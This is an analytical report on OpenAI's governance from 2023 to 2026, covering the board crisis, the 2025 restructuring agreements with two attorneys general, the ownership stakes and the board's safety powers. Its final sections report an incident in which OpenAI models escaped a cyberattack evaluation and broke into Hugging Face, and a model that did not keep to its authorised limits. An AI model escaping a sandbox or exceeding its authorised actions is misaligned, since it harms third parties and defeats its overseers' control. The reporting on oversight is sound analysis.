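Toner's position was also in dispute before the dismissal. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. He considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her removal. Altman's defenders can argue that this gave her a personal motive for her vote. The dispute also meant that the outside directors might have lost one of the four votes they needed if they had waited.

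### The law firm's review

As part of the deal, the new board commissioned an independent review. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself.

WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. The dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

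The firm was more critical of how the directors carried out the dismissal. It found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever's testimony supports these findings. He called the process "rushed" and attributed that to the board's inexperience "in board matters".

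The review's best-known conclusion is that the board acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can dismiss a chief executive for far less than conduct that would oblige it to, and loss of trust is an ordinary reason for doing so, so this conclusion does not amount to an acquittal. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the 2026 jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that failing to give directors complete and reliable information is unacceptable. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer for his opinion and asked him to assume that their version of the facts was true, so his testimony is good evidence of what boards are for but cannot show what Altman did.

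Outsiders cannot judge from the published summary whether Altman misled the board, because it does not list the statements the old directors thought false or give WilmerHale's view of each. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board under the deal that reinstated him, and a finding that he should not have returned would have reopened the crisis they came to settle. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but was too far removed to assess the investigation.

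On the same day, Altman rejoined the board with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline gave directors a way to get information without going through the chief executive, which the old board had badly needed. The board gained its safety powers later, in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety.

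### Why the vote did not hold

Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have outvoted him three to one, kept Shear as chief executive and let the staff leave. Investors and employees had signed documents putting the Charter ahead of their financial interests. These documents gave the board some protection in court, but they could not stop employees from resigning.

The staff had financial as well as personal reasons to want Altman back. Many owned equity, and OpenAI was preparing a sale in which they could cash in some of their shares. Time reported in 2024 that the dismissal put a valuation of more than $80 billion at risk. Employees might have signed the letter to save the sale, because they admired Altman, or for both reasons, and we cannot infer from the number of signatures how many had each motive. The board had told the staff almost nothing, and McCauley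 testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup".

Microsoft made the threat to leave believable. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied the computing power for its research. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged at the trial that he had offered to spend up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft did not need to demand anything after making an offer more than twice the size of its investment.

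Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI's research. A collapse at OpenAI would therefore have hurt Microsoft badly unless it could hire the people who did the work.

The offer also weakened the board's most drastic option, which was to let the company fail. A nonprofit board can, in principle, do this if the company endangers the mission, and Toner took that possibility seriously in her reply to the executives. But once Microsoft had offered to employ everyone, closing OpenAI would not have stopped the research, because the same people would have continued it at an ordinary listed company with no nonprofit above them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according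 to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Sutskever gave a simpler reason for switching sides: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, notes that he switched after Microsoft's offer and the threat of mass resignations.

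The staff could force the board to give in because OpenAI could not do its research without them. This check would weaken if AI systems that cannot resign took over that research.

### Would a better-prepared board have won?

Many observers concluded that no mission board could have withstood that much financial pressure. Time quotes the New York Times' verdict that "AI belongs to the capitalists now." The best evidence for this view is Microsoft's offer to the staff, which it could have made even if the board had explained itself well. Toner and McCauley similarly argued in The Economist in 2024 that self-regulation would prove unenforceable "under the pressure of immense profit incentives" and that governments had to play an active part. They had firsthand knowledge of the events, but this explanation is also more favorable to them than one that blames their mistakes.

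A good deal of evidence supports blaming the board's mistakes for its defeat. Nadella complained that the board had never explained the dismissal to him, and The American Bazaar reports that he called its conduct "amateur city". He also said he feared that all the employees would leave, which would have been bad for both companies. An investor with those worries might have accepted a new chief executive who could keep the staff. Nadella was defending Microsoft against a claim that it had helped OpenAI betray its charity, however, so it suited him to present his company as a worried partner. Altman himself wrote on his return that his leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". If he was right, the company could have survived his departure under someone the staff would follow.

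The board had no successor ready whom the staff would follow. Sutskever had talked with Murati about removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star, and she had supplied much of the evidence. But two days after appointing her, the directors replaced her with Shear, an outsider whom the staff had no reason to follow. They also considered handing the company to a competitor that weekend. On Monday Murati signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

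Giving reasons might not have saved the directors. By May 2026 four former colleagues had accused Altman under oath of dishonesty, and the memo's main charge was public. Yet he was still chief executive, and OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, was still on course to list its shares, as WSOC-TV reported. This weakens the idea that the facts alone would have turned investors against him. But an explanation might have had more effect on the first day, before the staff had taken sides and while Microsoft was asking for one.

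The directors also had reasons for acting in secret. To prepare properly, they would have had to question witnesses, sound out managers and warn Microsoft, and anyone they spoke to might have told Altman. Sutskever believed that Altman would then have stopped the process, and the directors' narrow majority gave them little room for delay. They won the vote by keeping quiet, but they had no allies when they needed them on Saturday.

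It seems most plausible that the board could be defeated because it depended on staff and on Microsoft, and that its mistakes made the defeat quick and complete. A better-prepared board might have kept Altman out if it had first won over enough of the people who could leave. But the board's power to remove him would still have been much weaker than the founding documents intended, because it required the agreement of employees who held equity and of a partner that wanted a return.

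In November 2026 Toner argued that safety cannot rest on trusting one executive. The board's conduct in 2023 supports her argument, because when its members stopped believing Altman's account of the company, they relied instead on a memo based largely on the account of another executive, Murati.

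## OpenAI's restructuring: two attorneys general bargain over nonprofit control

Thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI published a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It said it needed to raise more money than it had expected. In 2019 it had thought building AGI would take about $10 billion, but by December 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI (2024) said that investors wanted to back it but, at that scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

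### Why investors wanted ordinary shares

The capped-profit structure limited investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board could not directly consider their interests. OpenAI told California's attorney general in a letter that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of the nonprofit's role, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI avoided having to return $26.6 billion because investors accepted the new structure in exchange for the end of the caps.

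Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted that OpenAI needed the change. He argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds. This is a good argument about the first round, but later investors had lower caps. An investor who bought in at OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion with a cap of, say, eight times would start to lose money to the cap once the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, which investors were by then hoping for.

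### What the first plan would have taken from the nonprofit

Under the December 2024 plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it, hire its own staff, and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have been very rich but would have had no more say over AI than any other minority shareholder. Press reports in January 2025 put its stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

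Under OpenAI's existing licences, investors would gain nothing from AGI once OpenAI had built it. Fortune (2024) expected OpenAI to drop this exception, along with the limits on returns, if the plan turned it into a conventional company.

The main opposition came from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal and AI experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees. In April 2025 it wrote to the two officials who could stop the plan, attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) begins with OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which state that its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not "the private gain of any person". The coalition argued that building AGI is only a means to that purpose. Under Delaware law, it said, a charity has no power to act in a way that poses a "palpable and identifiable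 threat" to its purpose, even if disinterested directors approve. It argued that giving up control of a leading AI company would be such a threat, and that no sum of money could make up for it.

The last step is the most open to dispute. Controlling OpenAI serves the mission only while OpenAI is among the leading developers, and if the nonprofit's role drove investors away, the nonprofit might be left controlling a company with little influence. The coalition replied that OpenAI had not shown this. It pointed out that Altman had told Congress as recently as 2023 that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and said OpenAI had not adequately explained why the same safeguards were now an obstacle.

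The coalition also objected that the plan would end the attorneys general's authority over OpenAI's directors, which came from the nonprofit's control of the business. Only shareholders could then sue over how the company treated its mission, and most of them would want more profit.

Musk asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The attorney general refused, as OpenAI told the judge in Musk's own lawsuit in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The bargaining was therefore between OpenAI and the two attorneys general.

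### The reversal of May 2025

Jennings had opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to remove the nonprofit from control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the offices of the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the "engagement and prompting" of Jennings and Bonta. Neither account mentions a threat to sue, but both officials had the power to sue, and a lawsuit could have delayed the investment OpenAI was seeking.

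OpenAI kept its plan to remove the profit caps. Altman wrote to employees that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many. This explains why the public might need the caps less, but not why investors wanted them removed. If competition kept any one company from making enormous profits, the caps would never cost investors anything. Obsolete infers that investors saw a real chance of reaching them.

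SoftBank's response to the reversal supports that reading. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) cites Altman as saying that SoftBank stood by its commitment of up to $30 billion even though the nonprofit would stay in control. SoftBank seems to have cared more about what its shares could earn than about who appointed the board.

OpenAI had some leverage too. Its executives had suggested that the company might leave California if the restructuring failed, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Obsolete cites. But Altman said after the deal that he had promised Bonta not to threaten to leave. The attorneys general wrote to the board in September about deaths linked to ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI's charitable mission required the company to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

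### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

On 27 October 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, with mostly the same commitments. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors. Both the Foundation and shareholders can remove them, although Obsolete's summary suggests that only the Foundation can. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, which would be two directors on a board of eight.

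Shareholders would find it hard to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. If every share carries an equal vote on removal, and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. Microsoft, with about 27%, could block the attempt by abstaining. Even if a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so shareholders could not install their own directors. The prospect of dismissal might still discourage a director from delaying a profitable model.

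The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to change the company's mission, sell the business, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. But the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, so the approval rights don't protect the Foundation against its own directors.

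The agreement with the California Attorney General requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial return. This is much stricter than the balancing that the law ordinarily requires of a public benefit corporation. It also partly answers an objection that Not For Private Gain had raised in May, that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate changed the default. The ordinary balancing rule still applies to everything else, such as prices and lobbying. The coalition particularly regretted that this includes lobbying, since a company can protect its profits by opposing safety laws.

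The rule has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out almost a year after the deal. Second, a decision to train a larger model, or to let a model write most of the company's code, could count as a safety decision or an ordinary business decision, and that classification determines which standard applies.

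The other weakness is the mission itself. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that because the mission does not explicitly mention safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". Delaware reads the mission more broadly, as including the safe development of AGI. Even on that reading, a director could sincerely believe that a quick release benefits humanity most, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to fulfil its mission. In his May letter, Altman wrote that the good people do with AI will outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". The rule that forbids directors to release a model for the shareholders' sake would still let them release one because they share Altman's optimism.

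### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's, and oversees how OpenAI handles safety when developing and deploying models. It can require the company to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. California receives a copy, but the contract is not public, and neither is the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers. The memorandum mentions halting a release but does not separately mention halting training or internal use. Because the committee oversees development as well as deployment, it could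 argue that "mitigation measures" include halting those too. The unpublished documents may settle whether it could stop internal use of a model whose release it had blocked.

The committee's chairman, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on safety. This access would have greatly helped the directors of 2023, but it has the same limit they ran into. If executives do not tell the company's board about a problem, the clause does not require them to tell Kolter.

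Under another clause, the Foundation can ask OpenAI Group for staff, models and research to support the mission, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation could use this clause to have engineers examine a model for the committee without relying on the company's summary. But the decision rests with the whole Foundation board, and nearly all its members also sit on the company's board.

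### Two boards with almost the same members

When the deal closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The agreements require at least one more Foundation-only director within a year, but two such directors could not outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

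The overlap affects most of the Foundation's powers. The Foundation could replace OpenAI Group's directors if they favoured profit over the mission, but largely the same people would have to vote for this. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete, thinks the problem is less serious than it looks, because as Foundation directors they owe a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. That duty changes what the directors may lawfully do, but it is less clear that it changes how they think when they also sit on the company's board.

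California's remedy is annual training that teaches directors who serve on both boards how to put the charity first. OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer gives the training, together with outside lawyers.

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent. Independent directors may not work for the company, but the board itself decides whether a director has another interest that could compromise their judgment. Obsolete notes that Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an investor, run businesses that are OpenAI's customers or could gain from its success. A stricter judge might therefore question the independence of four of the eight directors, including Altman.

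### Who can enforce the agreements

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a cut to its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and a notice that leaves out material facts does not count. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Neither attorney general has a veto under the agreements, but the notice gives them time to go to court.

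| Commitment | Legal basis | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and removes directors | Company's certificate; both agreements | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Company's certificate; both agreements | The attorneys general; in principle shareholders, who have little reason to |
| SSC approves safety and security actions | Contract between the Foundation and the company | The Foundation; the attorneys general if it fails in its duty |
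| Notice to the attorneys general | Both agreements | The attorneys general |
| Company adopts OpenAI's Charter | Both agreements, but not the certificate | The attorneys general, with difficulty |

The Charter, in the last row, includes the promise to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first. According to the coalition, a lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the company only has to publish the Charter and treat it as its principles. The coalition thinks the promise would have to appear in the certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

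Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Customers, employees and members of the public have no rights under it. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, so it falls mainly to Jennings and her successors to sue on humanity's behalf. Both attorneys general consented on the condition that what OpenAI had told them was accurate, and could reopen the matter if it was not.

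Their strongest case would be against a clear breach, such as a missing notice or an attempt to abolish the SSC. Proving that the committee had approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons would be much harder, because a court would have to examine the directors' motives, and courts rarely overrule directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith.

Enforcement also depends on who is attorney general. OpenAI and California can end the memorandum at any time if both agree in writing, so a future attorney general friendlier to the company could release it from every clause. Attorneys general are elected, and the memorandum records that OpenAI brings California thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year. This has not stopped Bonta from suing the company. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he did so in November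 2026 over an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another AI company. His claims included public nuisance and unfair business practices, which a state can also bring against a company that no charity controls.

### Who owns OpenAI, and what the caps were worth

After the deal, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27%, worth about $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All shareholders now held ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

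The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. If the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, the Foundation gets additional shares, and the number grows with the price above that level. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. A source told The Information that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion.

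We can compare this with the old caps only by using invented inputs, because OpenAI never published the full terms and later investors' caps differed from the first round's. We assume that investors put in $50 billion with an average cap of 20 times their investment, so they could receive at most $1 trillion in total. We also assume that the nonprofit held 2% of the ordinary equity, as Reuters reported in 2023, and received everything above the caps. For simplicity, we count employees as investors and assume the company pays out its whole value at once.

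| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit under the caps | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $30 trillion | $29 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, the investors have not reached their caps, so the caps give the nonprofit nothing extra and its new stake is worth thirteen times as much as its old one. At $30 trillion, the caps would have limited the investors to $1 trillion, but with ordinary shares they and the employees receive $22.2 trillion. The two arrangements are worth the same to the nonprofit if the company is worth about $1.35 trillion.

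Obsolete derives a company valuation of $30.9 trillion from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. The caps could have been the better deal even if such an outcome was unlikely. If the company could only end up worth $500 billion or $30 trillion, the caps would have been worth more on average as long as the larger value had at least a 1 in 180 chance.

The caps would benefit the nonprofit much less if they rose by 20% a year, as press reports suggested. The investors' limit would then grow from $1 trillion to about $15.4 trillion in fifteen years. If the company were worth $30 trillion at that point, the nonprofit would receive $14.6 trillion. That is still almost twice what a 26% stake would bring, but the nonprofit would receive more under the caps only if the company were worth more than about $21 trillion.

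The warrant narrows the gap but does not close it. In the original example, if OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $4 trillion under the caps. It would now hold $1.3 trillion in shares, plus reportedly hundreds of billions from the warrant. If OpenAI were worth $30 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the nonprofit's stake to about 97% of the company to match the caps.

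The caps therefore mattered most if AI made its owners extremely rich, which was the situation OpenAI designed them for. Altman said in 2020 that the value AGI might capture was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The caps would have prevented this, but they would also have left $29 trillion to a charity whose few directors choose their own successors. The charity would have to spend the money on its purpose, but its directors would still have enormous power in deciding how.

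The argument for the new stake is that the Foundation can use it sooner. Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades for a surplus and never received one. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. Money spent on safety before AGI may well do more good than a much larger sum afterwards.

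The coalition worries that the warrant rewards the Foundation for fast growth and could bias the SSC towards releasing models. This is a fair concern, because the committee is supposed to ignore money. But the old profit caps gave the nonprofit an even larger reward for enormous success, because it would have kept all returns above them.

Mowshowitz, whom Obsolete cites, calls the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He argues that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company, before any payment for the lost profits. However, the Foundation kept some control, so how much it should have received depends on how much control it gave up.

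### What Microsoft gained and what AGI still triggered

Microsoft could also have blocked the restructuring but agreed to it in return for its stake and new contract terms. Microsoft's old rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI could therefore have cut its largest investor off from its most valuable technology by declaring AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would do so too early.

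The companies had also used a financial test for AGI, besides the Charter's definition. Willison, a software developer who traced the clause's history, cites a report that tied AGI to a system's ability to generate the total profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test depended on profit rather than the kind of work a system could do, so a system that could do most human work might not count as AGI if it made too little money.

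OpenAI (2025) listed the new terms on the day the deal closed. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and AGI would end Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

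Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI described these limits as significantly higher than the computing power used for the leading models of the time. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

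Several of these terms lasted only six months. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, subject to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder interprets the amendment as ending the AGI clause.

The nonprofit thereby lost a power that had no equivalent at other companies. If OpenAI had reached AGI, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it and would not have had to share it with Microsoft. The coalition calls the end of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI "a poignant loss". But a board with sole control of AGI would have held the kind of power that OpenAI's founders had refused to give Musk. The new terms make it less likely that only OpenAI's directors would have access to AGI, though the other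 party with access is Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies.

### How much control the nonprofit kept

The coalition called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first plan, mainly because the mission has priority in safety decisions and the SSC can halt a release. It also thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely than before. Although the old structure gave them wider legal authority, the new agreements give them specific promises to check and regular meetings at which to ask about them. The company's senior staff must be available every quarter and Foundation directors twice a year.

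In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen urged the attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023 and that the nonprofit's control was only formal. On this view, a larger stake could not fix the problem, because the people who ran the nonprofit no longer acted as a check on the business.

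The events of November 2023 support this criticism, and the agreements do not make staff less able to leave or OpenAI less dependent on its investors. But the SSC's power to delay a model is easier to use than the board's power to replace the chief executive. Delaying one model does not require employees to work for a new chief executive or put the whole company's value at risk, so it is less likely to provoke a revolt. The SSC's power would be hardest to use if it meant a long delay to a model on which the company's funding depended.

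OpenAI may also have accepted nonprofit control out of self-interest. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The coalition notes that if the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their exclusive right to appoint the company's board protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft and does little for the public.

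The financial part of OpenAI's case for the restructuring has held up best. OpenAI kept SoftBank's investment, and O'Brien (2026) writes in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the new structure paved the way for a stock market listing. The evidence that investors needed the nonprofit to give up control is much weaker, since they continued to invest after it stayed in control. OpenAI raised the capital it wanted by removing the caps on investors' returns, and the attorneys general used their leverage mostly to preserve the nonprofit's powers over safety.

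## OpenAI's boards in 2026: safety incidents and plans for a share sale

Nine months after the agreements of October 2025, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's directors, most of whom sat on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, had to oversee the response to this safety crisis while preparing the company to list its shares.

### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

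When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation had eight directors. All but Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 two finance executives joined both boards: David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial services company BNY. The Foundation cited their experience leading global institutions through technological change. Vince was once Goldman Sachs's chief risk officer, but neither man's official biography includes any work on AI safety. Their experience seems better suited to a company that will soon have public shareholders.

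Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, on 9 September. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation says he also sits on the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment gave the Foundation eleven directors, nine of whom also run the company.

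OpenAI had planned to move an existing director off the company's board. Two of the Foundation's eight directors, or 25%, would then have sat only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI added three people instead, so the share is two of eleven, or 18%. Both approaches satisfy the agreements. Shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the company's directors in a year, so the larger board lets them dismiss three instead of two.

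Christiano still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. He has agreed to stay out of its model evaluations and of anything there that concerns OpenAI. This deals with the conflict of interest, but it means he cannot help the centre evaluate other companies' models either.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". In 2023, Helen Toner's published criticism of OpenAI put her board seat in doubt, but the Foundation now praised Christiano as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were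 adequate. However, he and Kolter need four more votes to pass any motion on the full Foundation board.

### Who made the decisions after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the test's solutions.

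On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An important decision was therefore left to whoever was on duty. A committee with the power to halt a test can use that power only if someone tells it about the alert.

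It is also unclear when OpenAI understood what was happening. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity. California's attorney general later alleged that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Both accounts could be true if the security team saw strange activity but did not connect it to an attack on another company.

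OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from" the SSC and "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions in its research systems, which slowed research. By this account, executives chose the restrictions and told the committee about them. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the attack while the review continued.

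To stop the test, the SSC would have had to rely on its broad authority over how OpenAI develops models. Its best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped because one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Not For Private Gain notes that the attorneys general defined safety and security issues to include everything the committee's members do and decide. If the SSC had ordered a halt, the company's directors could not have weighed the order against shareholders' returns as they would an ordinary business matter.

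In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The two-week pause covered training meant for products. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many research projects involving its new model, Astra, until they met a tougher security standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes these decisions to OpenAI as a company. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

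| Decision in 2026 | Who made it, as far as the public record goes |
|---|---|
| Let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June | On-call staff |
| Restrict research systems after the attack | Management, which briefed the SSC |
| Review the attack | Management and outside advisers, with the SSC overseeing |
| Pause training in August | "OpenAI", with no body named |
| Pause training in September and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | "OpenAI", with no body named |

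No entry in the table shows the SSC or either board ordering anything. The committee might still be effective, because executives who expect an order often act before they receive one, but the record would look the same if the committee heard about decisions only after executives had made them. Who ordered a pause matters once the pause becomes expensive, because management can end a pause it chose for itself but would presumably need the committee's approval to end one the committee had ordered.

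The pauses delayed at least one of OpenAI's best products while the company was preparing to sell shares. This counts against the simplest prediction about commercial pressure, that a company in that position would never delay such products. But by then the attack was public and several governments were asking questions, so a release that went wrong could have hurt the share sale more than a delay would.

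### Three dismissed researchers write to the board

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni the week before. All three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They published an open letter to OpenAI's directors, the SSC and two advisory bodies, asking the company to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

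In the statement, the company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that.

The researchers denied mishandling information outside established procedures. They also denied telling The Information, a news site, about designs in OpenAI's latest models that make the models' reasoning harder to monitor. Financial Express sets out what each of them says happened:

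- **Wang** says OpenAI told her that she had lost her job for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and got no result. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive immediately.
- **Korbak** spoke to outside safety evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation, and believed that OpenAI's policies and norms allowed this.
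- **Balesni** was trying to keep the new models' reasoning open to monitoring, which required talking to outsiders. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, kept his managers informed, and had the support of some executives and board members.

The two sides may disagree more about the rules than about the facts. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its internal policies during the investigation. If so, staff could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule that their managers considered clear. But OpenAI says it has evidence of a more serious breach and has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair.

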